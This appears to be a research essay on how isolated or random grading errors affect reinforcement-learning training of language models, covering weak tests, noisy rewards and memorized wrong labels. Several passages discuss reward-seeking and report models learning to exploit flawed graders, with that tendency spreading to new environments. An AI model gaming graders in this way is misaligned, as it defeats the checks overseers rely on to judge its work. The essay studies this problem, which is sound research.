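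Suppose a run has 10,000 groups of responses, divided evenly among its environments. A trick that works in only one environment can earn reward in 1,000 groups if there are 10 environments, but in only 10 groups if there are 1,000. A strategy that works in every environment can earn reward in all 10,000 groups in both cases.

Exploiting an isolated grading mistake is an extreme case of a trick that works in only one place. As training becomes more varied, answering 42 is rewarded in a smaller share of updates, and the policy gains more from methods that work on most problems.

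However, variety favors strategies that work across environments, whether or not they are honest. The framework's example is reward-seeking, in which a model produces whatever it predicts the grader will reward. An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, led to the same hypothesis. In that model, reward-seeking can become dominant even if it is very rare at the start, provided the training is varied enough. The rarer it is at the start, the more variety is needed, and the boundary between the cases where it does and doesn't become dominant is nearly a straight line on a log-log plot.

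A reward-seeking strategy would benefit from any flaw that the policy could anticipate. Yudelson and Ivanov trained two large models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b, on a diverse set of programming environments with exploitable graders. Both models learned to exploit the graders, and the tendency carried over to unseen environments with a different structure. A reward-seeking policy has much less to gain from isolated mistakes. To benefit from a wrong answer key of 42, it would have to guess both that the key was wrong and what it contained, and if the mistake is truly isolated, nothing in the problem helps with either guess.

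### Does the bad reasoning spread?

The most serious objection to the argument so far is that every wrong answer is produced by some method, which may also apply to other problems. Rewarding the response that ends in 42 also reinforces the method that produced it, even if that method is faulty. A single wrong answer key could therefore teach the policy to count endpoints incorrectly everywhere.

A feature of a response can become more common even if the grader doesn't score it. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) demonstrates this with a small simulated policy trained by GRPO. The reward function stayed the same throughout and depended only on the quality of an action, while the experimenters varied how an unrewarded trait correlated with that quality. Positively correlated traits became more common, and negatively correlated traits became less common.

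*Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training* (2026) gives a formula for the change in one training step, which it identifies with a term in the Price equation from evolutionary biology:

change in a feature's average level ≈ learning rate × covariance of the feature with reward

The paper concerns training on learned models of human preferences, and its main expected example is response length. If the reward model starts to score formatting more highly, longer responses may get higher scores because they tend to contain more formatting, and training may then make responses longer.

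This formula also contains the answer to the second half of the objection, because the covariance runs over all the problems in training. Suppose the training set has 200 counting problems, and the policy miscounts endpoints in 20 percent of its responses to each. On the problem with the wrong key, miscounting raises the expected reward by 1. On the other 199, where it usually leads to a wrong answer and a correct grade, it lowers the expected reward by 0.5. On average over the 200 problems it lowers the reward by 0.49. For a feature that is either present or absent, the covariance on a problem is

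f(1 − f) × difference in reward

where f is the share of responses that have the feature. With f at 0.2, the average covariance is 0.16 × −0.49, or about −0.08, so miscounting becomes less common in spite of the wrong key.

Miscounting would spread only if about a third of the counting problems had wrong answer keys that rewarded it. GRPO would lower that figure because its division by the standard deviation gives extra weight to rare rewarded responses, but a single wrong key would still be far from enough.

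Measurements from real training support averaging over all problems. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) predicts how behaviors change during reinforcement learning from how common they are beforehand and how much advantage they bring. After fitting one constant to a single run, the developers predicted the gains in each component of the reward across 318 runs, and their predictions had a correlation of 0.79 with the outcomes. The same method correctly predicted whether a misbehavior would grow or shrink under different reward functions. According to this method, a way of responding that earns extra reward on one problem in thousands is too rare to gain much, however large its advantage on that problem.

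Correct grading can also suppress a habit as it starts to spread. Once the policy reliably solves the correctly graded counting problems, all the responses to each one earn the same reward, so training on them no longer discourages miscounting. If the wrong key then made miscounting slightly more common on those problems, some responses would fail, the rewards would differ again, and the updates would reduce the habit. This works only if training still includes enough of these problems.

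The reply depends on the faulty reasoning lowering the reward on other problems, which it doesn't always do. If miscounting lowered the expected reward by only 0.01, wrong answer keys on about 1 percent of the counting problems, or two out of 200, would be enough to balance it. Some features don't lower the reward at all. Graders that check only the final answer do not penalize an unjustified step that happens to lead to the right number, or a preference for shorter solutions on problems where brevity does no harm. Correctly graded problems then do nothing to discourage these features, and the effect is limited only because unrelated mistakes favor different ones. For example, one rewarded error may come from an unusually short response and the next from an unusually long one.

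A grading mistake can also affect other problems when training includes few correctly graded problems that use the same reasoning. If a training set contains only one problem on an obscure formula and its answer key is wrong, the policy may learn a wrong version of the formula and apply it whenever the formula comes up. This would be a learned behavior, though a narrow one. If many mistakes reward the same kind of reasoning, as may happen when the wrong labels come from the model's own errors, they are no longer isolated, and their combined effect grows in proportion to their number.

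## What training runs with scattered mistakes show

If unrelated grading mistakes mostly cancel out across problems, a policy trained on many of them should lose some accuracy without picking up new habits. Most relevant experiments use redrawn errors, because researchers can inject them at any rate. The closest experiment on isolated mistakes uses short Python exercises whose original tests always accept certain wrong programs.

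### Errors redrawn at each grading

Under redrawn errors, right responses out-earn wrong ones on average by 1 − false positive rate − false negative rate. Statisticians call this gap Youden's index, or J. If r* is the true reward, 1 or 0, then

expected reward = false positive rate + J × r*

*Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2026) derives this formula and applies it to the GRPO update. Subtracting the group's mean cancels the false positive rate, because that rate adds the same amount to every response's expected reward. In a group with six right responses and two wrong ones, a perfect grader would put the right ones 0.25 above the mean and the wrong ones 0.75 below it. If J is 0.7, the noise multiplies both distances by 0.7, which makes them 0.175 and 0.525 on average. Dividing by the standard deviation changes the size of this factor but not its sign, so the average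 update keeps its direction as long as J is positive.

Rad and colleagues tested this by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, on about 10,200 Python problems for two epochs. They flipped verdicts at random, separately for each response. Before training, the model solved about 12.8 percent of the validation problems on the first attempt. Afterward it solved the following shares:

| J | False positive rate | False negative rate | Validation accuracy |
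|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

Accuracy rose whenever J was positive, barely changed when J was 0, and collapsed when J was slightly negative. In experiments by Egashira and colleagues, random errors also mostly delayed learning.

The theory behind the table also predicts that noise affects only the speed of learning, not the final accuracy ("rate, not fate"). Two epochs are too few to test that, and other results are evidence against it. El Mansouri and colleagues prove that with a KL penalty, noisy training settles at a strictly lower accuracy than clean training. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* reports a lasting gap for two small Qwen models on grade-school mathematics, even with many more responses per problem.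 In those runs, false negatives did more harm than false positives, the reverse of the pattern in the table's two rows with a J of 0.3. Redrawn errors can therefore lower accuracy permanently, and J alone doesn't determine by how much.

### Flipping whole groups and single responses

In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) introduced grading errors while training Qwen3 8B on MBPP. Each time a problem came up, they randomly either reversed the test verdicts on all 16 responses or left them all unchanged. At flip rates up to 20 percent, the average score on 90 validation exercises stayed within 1 point of the clean runs' 89.0, and at 30 percent it was 2 points lower. These differences are smaller than the uncertainty. At 20 percent, the 95 percent interval runs from 2.9 points worse than clean training to 1.8 points better. The best scores fell by about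 8 points at a flip rate of 40 percent and by about 30 at 50 percent.

Flipping single responses appears to do more damage than flipping groups at the same rate. With 10 percent noise, the final score was 88.3 for group flips and 86.3 for single flips, compared with 88.4 for clean training, although only two runs used single flips. A second model, GLM4 9B, showed a larger difference in the same direction.

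The average reward of each response is the same under both kinds of noise, but the advantages differ. Reversing a whole group turns every advantage A into −A. If this happens with probability p, the average advantage is

(1 − 2p) × A

which at 10 percent noise is 80 percent of its clean value. Single flips can also create contrasts where there were none. Take a group of eight wrong responses. A group flip gives all eight a 1, so every advantage remains 0. If each verdict flips separately with a probability of 10 percent, there is a 57 percent chance that at least one wrong response earns a reward, and a lone one gets the advantage of +2.65 familiar from the wrong key.

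Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, had expected the opposite. They argued that single flips only make rewards sparser, so they flipped the rewards for whole questions. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics with PPO, an older algorithm that estimates advantages with a second model instead of a group average. With 40 percent of questions flipped, accuracy on MATH500 rose from about 5 percent to a peak of 72.0 percent, compared with 75.9 percent with clean rewards. At 50 percent, where J is 0, training failed.

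This result also applies to fixed errors. The policy reached its plateau within 150 steps of 128 questions each, or at most 19,200 questions from a set of 57,000. If the training program drew questions without repetition, as is usual, the policy saw each question at most once. When a question appears only once, a fixed grading error has the same effect as one that is redrawn each time. Reversing the grading on even 40 percent of questions therefore did little harm to the accuracy of a strong model that saw each of them once.

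A weaker model, Llama-3.1-8B, did much worse in the same study, collapsing at 30 percent flips. Gupta and Joshi point out that J was still 0.4, for which the formula predicts only slower learning. Lv and colleagues attribute the collapse to poor reasoning ability, since the model also did badly with clean rewards. The formula describes only the average update, not the random variation around it. When a policy rarely gets anything right, the average update is already small, so noise can more easily outweigh it.

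### Why random rewards sometimes help

Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Random rewards have J = 0, meaning they contain no information about correctness, so training on them should have achieved nothing. The result is a real objection to the idea that scattered mistakes teach little, because it shows that noise alone can change a policy a great deal.

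Researchers disagree about the cause. One explanation is GRPO's clipping, which limits how much an update can change a token's probability, in proportion to its current value. With a limit of 20 percent, a token at 0.9 can rise to 1, while a token at 0.01 can rise only to 0.012. Random updates may therefore favor whatever the model already tends to write. This model often works through math problems in code, which happens to help it solve them.

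Another explanation is that the model had seen the test problems before. Given the first 60 percent of each MATH500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6 percent of the problems, while Llama-3.1-8B could complete 3.8 percent. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) therefore generated new arithmetic problems that no model could have memorized. Only accurate rewards produced steady improvement on these problems.

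*Mirage or Method?* (2025) argues that contamination can't be the full explanation, and that the effect of random rewards depends on whether the model is already good at the kind of task. Random rewards gave Llama-3.1-8B no meaningful improvement in mathematics, but they improved both Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on two kinds of logic task that suited them. Gupta and Joshi consider the question open, partly because the studies used different prompts, models and clipping settings.

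In all these explanations, the gains come from something the model could already do. Lv and colleagues deliberately produced a similar effect by rewarding phrases such as "First, I need to" and ignoring the answer. Accuracy peaked at 70.2 percent, almost as high as with correct rewards, but later fell because the model kept revisiting its reasoning until it ran out of space.

The objection does show that noise can change a policy's habits. It doesn't show that policies learn from the content of individual grading mistakes, because random rewards have no consistent content to learn. The policy already wrote code in its responses to many problems, and the update strengthened that habit on all of them. A wrong answer key on one problem changes the rewards for that problem only, so its effect is much narrower.

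Comparing a policy before and after noisy training mixes the effect of the grading mistakes with the other effects of training. It is better to compare the noisily trained policy with one trained the same way but with a more accurate grader.

### Where the approximation breaks down

Redrawn errors only partly imitate isolated mistakes. If a problem's answer key is wrongly 42, J is negative on that problem in every epoch, even if J is high over the whole training set. Only the mistake's effects on other problems can average out. Plesner and colleagues say that their controlled runs do not model persistent blind spots.

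Wrong labels that stay fixed throughout training do reduce accuracy in mathematics. In Zhu and Kang's experiments, as Gupta and Joshi summarize them, average accuracy over five benchmarks fell by 1.5 points with 10 percent wrong labels and by 9.8 points when every label was wrong. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* found that model families differed much as they did under random flips. Qwen models still improved on new problems when nearly all the labels were wrong. Llama models earned high rewards in training but did worse on new problems, which suggests that they had fitted the wrong answers.

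The wrong labels in both studies came from a model's mistakes, so they were not clearly isolated. Weak tests for programming exercises cause grading mistakes that nobody designed for an experiment.

### Training on weak tests

Zhang trained two copies of Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct on the same 250 MBPP exercises, using GRPO with eight responses per exercise for 400 steps. Each run was repeated with five random seeds. The only difference was that one copy earned a reward for passing the three original tests for each exercise, while the other earned it for passing an extended set from MBPP+, with about 105 tests per exercise.

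Zhang then repeated the whole experiment with two other models, deepseek-coder-1.3b-instruct and Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. Zhang had written down the main comparisons and the criteria for judging them before collecting the data, which makes it harder to pick a flattering result afterward.

To measure what carried over, Zhang gave both policies 292 exercises that neither had trained on, 128 from MBPP and 164 from another collection, HumanEval+. Zhang graded every solution with the extended tests, regardless of which tests the policy had trained with.

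The policy trained with the weak tests collected 8.37 percentage points more reward during training than the other policy, but did only 0.20 points worse on the new exercises. The one-sided 95 percent upper bound on that gap is 0.75 points, half of the 1.5 points Zhang had set in advance as the largest acceptable loss.

Most of the extra reward came from easier grading, since even two equally good policies would have scored differently on the two sets of tests. On the training exercises, 49.97 percent of the weakly graded policy's programs passed both sets, while 50.42 percent of the other policy's programs passed the extended set. The rates were almost equal even though passing both sets is slightly harder than passing the extended set alone.

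Both policies improved, by 2.3 to 2.9 points on the new MBPP exercises and by 1.6 to 1.7 points on HumanEval+, so a failure to learn doesn't explain the small gap between them. But the gains were modest, and a loss of 0.75 points would be roughly a third of them. Zhang warns that five seeds cannot reliably detect a true gap between about 0.2 and 1.5 points. The result puts an upper limit on the average damage but doesn't show that there was none.

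### What the weak tests rewarded

Zhang audited the exercises using the 16 programs the untrained model had written for each, measuring the share of passing programs that failed the extended tests. This share predicted which exercises would give more undeserved reward during training. Across 216 exercises, the rank correlation between the share and the undeserved reward was 0.80, where 1 would mean exactly the same order. Controlling for the exercises' difficulty lowered it only to 0.79.

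On the 77 exercises the audit had flagged, 45.9 percent of the rewarded programs failed the extended tests, compared with 2.1 percent on the other exercises. If the policy had been finding ways to exploit weak tests, undeserved reward should also have spread to exercises where the untrained model had rarely received it.

A program that fails the extended tests isn't necessarily wrong, because the tests have faults too. Some reject correct code, some use inputs that the exercise rules out, and some require a convention that the exercise doesn't mention. Zhang therefore reviewed all 2,821 programs from the Qwen runs that were rewarded but failed these tests, using written rules that a person had approved. Of these programs, 47.57 percent contained real bugs. The 95 percent interval is wide, from 36.4 to 60.5 percent, because the programs cluster on certain exercises.

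An earlier version of the rules put the share at 68.84 percent. The share fell as Zhang identified more cases where the tests were at fault, and no new rule could have raised it, so the final figure is unlikely to be an exaggeration. The drop also shows how hard it is to tell a grader's mistakes from a policy's.

It also affects the main comparison. The extended tests were a better grader but still imperfect, so some correct programs must have gone unrewarded in training, and the extended tests also graded the new exercises. A perfect grader might have produced a gap somewhat larger than 0.20 points.

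The pattern held in the other models, with some variation:

| Measurement | Qwen, 1.5B | DeepSeek, 1.3B | Llama, 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation between the audit and undeserved reward | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| Undeserved share of reward on flagged exercises, minus the share on the rest | 43.8 points | 45.6 points | 34.4 points |
| Real bugs among rewarded programs that failed the extended tests | 47.6% | 45.4% | 62.8% |

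The Llama figure in the last row is the least certain, because Zhang checked that model's programs less thoroughly.

### Selected, not taught

Zhang sums up the findings as "selected, not taught". Suppose an exercise asks for the largest number in a list, and every test list contains only positive numbers. A program that starts with 0 as its largest number so far passes, although it would fail on a list of negative numbers. If the untrained model writes this program in 2 of 16 attempts and a correct one in 6, a quarter of the rewarded programs are wrong before training has changed anything. The tests have selected these wrong programs from what the model already wrote. Training would be teaching mistakes if it raised that quarter to a half, or produced wrong programs that the model wouldn't otherwise have written.

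When a correct program and a wrong one both pass the tests in a group, GRPO gives them the same advantage, so training does little to favor the wrong one. The risk is greater in groups where only wrong programs pass. In 11.9 to 13.9 percent of groups with at least one passing program, depending on the model, none of the passing programs also satisfied the extended tests. If the policies had been learning to exploit the weak tests, such groups should have become more common during training, but Zhang detected no increase in any of the three models.

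The overall share of undeserved reward didn't grow either. In the Qwen runs it averaged 14.5 percent in the first quarter of training and 15.2 percent in the last, a difference well within the noise. The share stayed level in the Llama runs and fell slightly in the DeepSeek runs.

Rad and colleagues' theory would predict a steady decline, because weak tests still pass correct programs more often than wrong ones on average, which makes J positive. The difference probably arises because the theory assumes that every wrong response has the same chance of a reward. When the errors are fixed, a particular wrong program passes every time and earns as much as a correct one, so the rewards do nothing to remove it.

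Zhang also checked whether the policy had settled on particular wrong programs. On the exercise with the most confirmed bugs, all 55 buggy programs were different. This rules out the repetition of one memorized program, but the policy could still have learned a misunderstanding of the exercise that all 55 share. A search through the programs of all three models found no signs of reward hacking.

The most direct evidence comes from models that had no reinforcement learning on these exercises. Zhang picked 11 cases in which wrong programs kept earning rewards, had the three untrained models write new programs for them, and kept only the programs that passed the weak tests but failed the extended ones. In 9 of the 11 cases, the typical wrong output was at least as common among these programs as after training. The count drops to 7 if the programs of all three models are pooled instead of averaged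 by model. Either way, the untrained models already made most of these mistakes.

Zhang did not plan this comparison or the count of real bugs in advance, so they carry less weight than the measured gap on new exercises. Still, three separate signs fit the same explanation: the share stayed level, the programs varied, and the same errors appeared before training.

A slow change in the underlying probabilities might also not show up in sampled programs. For the DeepSeek and Llama models, Zhang compared how much training had raised the log-probability of wrong programs that passed and of correct ones. After adjusting for length, Zhang detected no preference for the wrong ones. The smallest difference the method could detect was between 0.001 and 0.0024 per token. Over a 100-token program, a difference of 0.0024 per token amounts to an increase of about 27 percent in the program's probability,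 so the method could have missed a modest preference.

Even when the share of passes that are undeserved stays constant, training can do some harm on exercises with weak tests. If a policy's pass rate rises from 40 to 60 percent and 15 percent of its passes are undeserved throughout, undeserved passes grow from 6 to 9 percent of all the programs it writes. The policy then writes certain wrong programs more often than before on exercises whose tests accept them. This counts as absorbing a mistake about one problem rather than learning a new way of responding.

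### Twice as many steps

A policy might need more than 400 steps to start exploiting weak tests, so Zhang trained the DeepSeek and Llama models in new 800-step runs, with three seeds for each set of tests. The main sign of growing exploitation, again chosen in advance, was a rise in the share of groups in which only wrong programs passed. None of the 12 runs showed a clear rise, and the average change was about −0.01 percentage points per 100 steps for both models. Correct programs became more common over the same period, so training was still having an effect.

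The DeepSeek runs provide stronger evidence than the Llama runs. They had a good chance of detecting a rise of 0.43 points per 100 steps, or about 3.4 points over the whole run. The Llama runs had a good chance of detecting a rise only if it was at least 1.0 point per 100 steps, and they would have missed a total rise of about 4 points roughly 63 percent of the time.

By one estimate, the share of the Llama model's programs that passed undeservedly rose by about 0.16 points per 100 steps. Most of that increase came early, when the model was passing more tests in general. Undeserved passes would increase in this way if they stayed a constant share of all passes.

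### Signs of spread to new exercises

An average over 292 exercises could hide a narrower effect. If training with weak tests made a policy more likely to fail on cases that those tests miss, it should do worse on new exercises where the model is prone to such errors. There was a hint of this in the Qwen runs. On the 47 new MBPP exercises that the audit classed as leaky, the policy trained with weak tests scored 1.60 points lower than the other policy. On the remaining 81, the gap was 0.03 points.

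The hint is weak. Zhang found it after seeing the data, and five exercises account for 60 percent of it. It is considerably less convincing after allowing for the other ways of dividing up the exercises. With the DeepSeek model the gap was reversed, and the weakly trained policy was ahead by 1.39 points. The Llama result was in the same direction as Qwen's but too uncertain to be much evidence. Still, the hint is the closest thing to a learned habit observed in this experiment, and a larger study could settle whether it is real.

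In one respect, the experiment was a harder test than the claim requires, because the gaps in MBPP's tests are probably not all unrelated. Sets of three tests often leave out the same cases, such as empty lists or negative numbers, and a policy could have learned to ignore those cases everywhere. It showed no clear tendency to do so, which is more reassuring than the same result would be for wrong answer keys with nothing in common.

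The models were small, however, with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and the exercises take only a few lines of code. A more capable policy might learn regularities in the tests that these models missed. Longer programs also leave more room for errors that tests don't catch. Zhang cites work on long coding tasks in which the gap between passing the checks and being correct widened by 28 percentage points for each tenfold increase in code size, and other work in which policies increasingly exploited scoring rubrics as training continued. Those results don't contradict the MBPP findings, because they concern flaws that a policy can use repeatedly. But nobody has run the same comparison of weak and extended tests on a large model.

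## How repeated passes let a policy memorize a mistaken answer

If an answer key wrongly gives 42 for a problem, learning that answer doesn't help the policy on other problems, but the grader rewards it each time the same problem comes up. The policy can therefore learn to answer 42 to that problem's exact wording. This habit can't earn further reward in a single pass through the data, because the problem appears only once, but over fifty passes it can be rewarded on every pass.

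### How many visits it takes

Each time a problem comes up in training, the policy makes one visit to it, sampling a group of responses and learning from their rewards. Suppose 42 starts out as 1 answer in 8. Its odds are 1 to 7, and its log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds, are −1.95. To become 9 answers in 10, it needs log-odds of +2.20, a rise of about 4.1. If every visit added 0.1, that would take 42 visits (the match with the answer is a coincidence):

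| Visits | Share of responses that answer 42 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 12.5% |
| 1 | 13.6% |
| 6 | 20.7% |
| 20 | 51% |
| 42 | 90% |

The figure of 0.1 is an assumption, and the result depends heavily on it. At 0.5 per visit, 9 visits would be enough, while at 0.05 it would take 83. The push also changes as 42 becomes more likely. By Bay and Yearick's formula, with eight responses per group, it is about twice as strong at even odds as at either end of the climb. When the chance of 42 is 1 in 100, the push is about a tenth as strong as at 1 in 8, so getting from 1 in 100 to 1 in 8 would take nearly a hundred more visits.

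One experiment gives a rough idea of how fast a policy memorizes. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) describes training a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model for 20 epochs on MATH, a set of competition problems. After epoch 5, the success rate on the training problems rose from 68.69 to 77.06 percent, while accuracy on validation problems stayed near 72 percent. Since accuracy on new problems didn't improve, most of the late rise was probably specific to the training problems. The rise is about 0.43 in log-odds over fifteen visits to each problem, or 0.03 per visit. A single problem can move faster than this average, which includes problems whose responses all earn the same reward.

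The other estimate comes from *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*. Before training, 6.3 percent of the model's answers to the single problem matched the dataset's label, 12.8. The policy was matching it almost every time before step 100, which requires an average rise of at least 0.05 per step. But each step contained 128 copies of the problem, with eight responses to each. In ordinary training, a step would include only one group of responses to the problem, and their effect on the policy would normally be smaller. Neither experiment measured the effect of a wrong answer key on a single visit, but 0.1 looks more likely to be too high than too low.

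Partial memorization can start much sooner. *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* (2026) examines false statements that a model invented during reinforcement learning and that training then reinforced. The model's recall of these statements rose during the first epoch and stayed at about the same level through a second. The effect was strongest for hard questions, probably because a rewarded response gets a larger advantage when few others in its group succeed. This is a much weaker effect than answering 42 nine times out of ten, but it means that a single pass isn't always harmless.

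### What makes it faster or slower

The number of visits to each problem is the number of steps times the number of problems per step, divided by the size of the training set. A run of 400 steps with 128 problems per step visits each problem 64 times on average if there are 800 problems, and less than once if there are 57,000. Memorizing a mistaken answer is therefore mainly a risk with small training sets.

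Near-duplicate problems add visits that this calculation doesn't include. If people copy a problem from one collection to another, they may copy its wrong key too. Five slightly reworded copies over six epochs would give the policy thirty chances to learn the same wrong answer. A near-duplicate with the correct key would counteract the wrong one, because an update on one copy carries over strongly to the other.

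Most research on repetition concerns pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. *FictionalQA* (2025) summarizes this research as showing that repetition reliably increases memorization, removing duplicates reduces it, and larger models memorize after fewer repetitions. The same is probably true in reinforcement learning, except that a policy can only memorize a wrong answer it produces itself.

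The time between passes over the same text may also matter. *Train Smarter, Not Longer* (2026) describes a window during which a language model retains what it learned from a text. If an epoch lasts longer than that window, the model forgets some of what it learned before it sees the text again. That would weaken memorization in large training sets. But the false statements in the hallucination experiment did not fade over an extra epoch, so forgetting isn't a dependable safeguard.

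Correctly labeled problems slow memorization, as the early-learning theorem describes, but their effect shrinks as training goes on. Suppose that in each epoch the wrong key adds 0.1 to the log-odds of 42 and the other problems together subtract 0.15. At first, the log-odds fall by 0.05 per epoch. Once the policy solves half of the other problems every time, that half stops contributing, so the amount subtracted drops to about 0.075 and the log-odds start to rise. The mislabeled problem keeps raising them as long as some of the policy's responses to it match the key and others don't.

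Clipping roughly limits how fast a token's probability can rise. With a limit of 20 percent, the reward stops directly raising a token's probability once that probability has risen by a fifth. Going from 1 in 8 to more than 9 in 10 takes eleven such rises, so clipping protects a run with a few epochs but not one with fifty.

The KL penalty does surprisingly little to prevent memorization. In the hallucination experiment, it lowered the average memorization score by only 0.52 points, probably because developers often give it a very small weight. Both the one-example experiments and those of Yang and colleagues used 0.001. In a simplified model with only two possible answers, the penalty's pull at that weight is hundreds of times weaker than the push from the rewards, even after the probability of answering 42 has reached 9 in 10.

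### How mislabeled problems fall behind

Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 800 mathematics problems, with wrong labels on 10 to 90 percent of them. They ran each share once with inactive wrong labels and once with active ones. Both versions had the same number of correct labels, so comparing them separates the harm done by rewarding wrong answers from the cost of having fewer useful problems. The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks and on three benchmarks in science and other academic subjects:

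| Share of wrong labels | Mathematics, inactive | Mathematics, active | Other subjects, inactive | Other subjects, active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44.5% | 38.2% | 60.9% | 56.8% |
| 30% | 38.7% | 37.0% | 58.0% | 52.6% |
| 50% | 36.1% | 35.5% | 57.2% | 49.1% |
| 70% | 36.8% | 35.0% | 54.7% | 46.7% |
| 90% | 36.2% | 21.7% | 51.8% | 25.8% |

Before training, the policy averaged 24.8 percent in mathematics and 27.7 percent in the other subjects. When 90 percent of the labels were wrong but inactive, it had only 80 usable problems and still gained more than 11 points in mathematics. It ended up worse than it started when 90 percent of the labels were wrong and active.

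The active labels lowered accuracy more than the inactive labels at every share, though in mathematics the gap was below 2 points at shares from 30 to 70 percent. Gaps that small may be chance, since accuracy with inactive labels was slightly higher at 70 percent than at 50. In the other subjects, the gap grew from about 4 points to about 8 before the collapse at 90 percent.

Active labels therefore affected results well beyond the problems they were attached to. But this is weak evidence that the model learned a behavior, because the wrong labels came from its own mistakes and may have rewarded similar errors on many problems. The scores in other subjects also depend on more than knowledge. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the model's score rose from 35.8 to 86.3 percent after training with 10 percent inactive labels. The model can't have learned that much science from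 800 mathematics problems, so most of the gain probably came from better reasoning habits or from stating answers in the expected form. Active labels may have interfered with either.

With half the labels wrong, accuracy on correctly labeled and mislabeled problems diverged late in training. That is consistent with memorization but doesn't prove it, because a mislabeled problem gets no useful reward of its own and would fall behind even if the policy never learned the wrong label. Where accuracy leveled off is more informative. With inactive labels, the policy's most common answer was right on over 70 percent of the problems, compared with about 60 percent with active labels.

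Memorized wrong answers could explain the difference if the labels stayed the same, but Yang and colleagues don't say whether they kept each active label for later visits. If they chose a new one each time, the policy had no single wrong answer to memorize, and the damage came from rewarding a changing set of mistakes.

### Correcting the key in time

Yang and colleagues use the early rise in right answers to correct the labels. Their method, Online Label Refinement, starts with about five epochs of ordinary training. Each time a problem comes up, the method records the most common of the eight answers and the share of responses that gave it. After the first five or so epochs, it replaces the label with the current most common answer if the recorded share has been rising by more than 0.05 per epoch on average and that answer has also been the most common over the problem's history. Otherwise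 it keeps the original label.

When half the labels were wrong but inactive, the method raised average accuracy in mathematics from 36.1 to 44.9 percent, about the same as with 10 percent wrong labels. When the wrong labels were active, accuracy rose from 35.5 to 41.9 percent. Across all shares of wrong labels, the average gain was 3.6 points for inactive labels and 3.9 for active ones. More than 90 percent of the answers the method selected were right. With 4,000 problems, the gains were 5.6 points for inactive labels and 3.6 for active ones, but a larger model, Qwen3-8B-Base, gained only 0.3 and 1.2 points.

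The gains with active labels depend on precise settings. Lowering the threshold from 0.05 to 0.025 reduced accuracy from 41.9 to 35.4 percent, no better than without the method, and raising it to 0.075 reduced accuracy to 36.8 percent. Starting the corrections after two, six or eight epochs gave between 36.3 and 37.1 percent. A developer using different data therefore couldn't count on the full improvement.

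The method also can't distinguish a right answer from a wrong one that the policy is memorizing, since both become steadily more common. If the mistaken key is 42, and 42 is already the most common answer and its share is rising, the method leaves the key unchanged. Corrections therefore have to start before the policy has learned the wrong answer, but late enough for the right one to stand out.

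*DE-Venus* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a later system from the same group that can carry corrections over to the next training run. Extra passes collect the policy's answers without training on them. A separate program then writes a corrected dataset and a list of the changes, which a person could check.

### A single problem, visited thousands of times

The most extreme case of repetition is a training set with one problem. In the one-example experiments, each step included 1,024 responses to that problem. The policy began to overfit around step 1,400, after writing more than a million responses. By step 1,860, its responses to the training problem mixed the correct calculation with meaningless text in several languages. The policy still wrote normal solutions to new problems and scored 74 percent on MATH500.

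The nonsense appeared only on the training problem, even though training included no other problems to discourage it elsewhere. The policy must have tied it to that problem's wording. This is good evidence that a habit learned through repetition can stay limited to the problem where it was learned, although the nonsense accompanied a rewarded answer and wasn't the reason for the reward.

More general habits did spread to test problems. Late in training, responses to these problems used the words "rethink", "recheck" and "recalculate" more often. Much of the improvement in accuracy also came from a general change, better formatting of answers. According to the conference version of *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, accuracy on MATH500 rose from 36.0 to 73.6 percent, and only 8.6 points of that rise went beyond format correction.

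This helps explain the results with deliberately wrong labels. The policy that learned to answer 4 scored 57.0 percent on MATH500. In a separate run on 1,209 problems, the researchers rewarded any final answer the grader could read, right or wrong, and the policy scored 65.0 percent. Learning the answer 4 therefore seems to have lowered the policy's score on other problems by several points. The untrained model already got most of the working right, so rewarding 4 favored responses in which it had gone wrong, and there were no other training problems to counteract this. It is unclear from the lower score whether the policy began to answer 4 elsewhere or calculated less reliably. On AIME 2024, a harder competition test, the policy that learned to answer 4 scored 9.2 percent, about the same as the 9.6 percent for the policy trained on the unguessable label.

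A run with many wrong labels is closer to ordinary training. The researchers altered a random share of the labels for the same 1,209 problems, mostly by adding or subtracting a number up to 10 or changing the sign. These errors have little in common. Training for up to 2,000 steps with 128 problems per step would use each problem about 212 times. Average accuracy on six benchmarks was 35.9 percent with the original labels, 34.6 percent with 60 percent of them altered, and 31.2 percent with 90 percent altered.

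Hundreds of unrelated wrong answer keys, repeated many times, therefore did little harm to accuracy on other problems. The result has two weaknesses. The reported accuracy comes from each run's best checkpoint, which would hide damage that appeared later, and the policy may rarely have produced the altered answers. Even when trained on the original labels, it didn't match all of them after 2,000 steps. Repetition gives a policy more chances to memorize, but on many problems it may never produce the answer in the key.

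### Does a memorized mistake stay local?

Supervised training tests this more directly, because the model is trained to imitate every response it sees, right or wrong. In *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026) trained Olmo3-7B repeatedly on the same long worked solutions. In their main runs, the model correctly predicted 98 percent of the tokens in its training responses after 16 epochs and practically all of them after 32. Its accuracy on new problems also improved over the same training.

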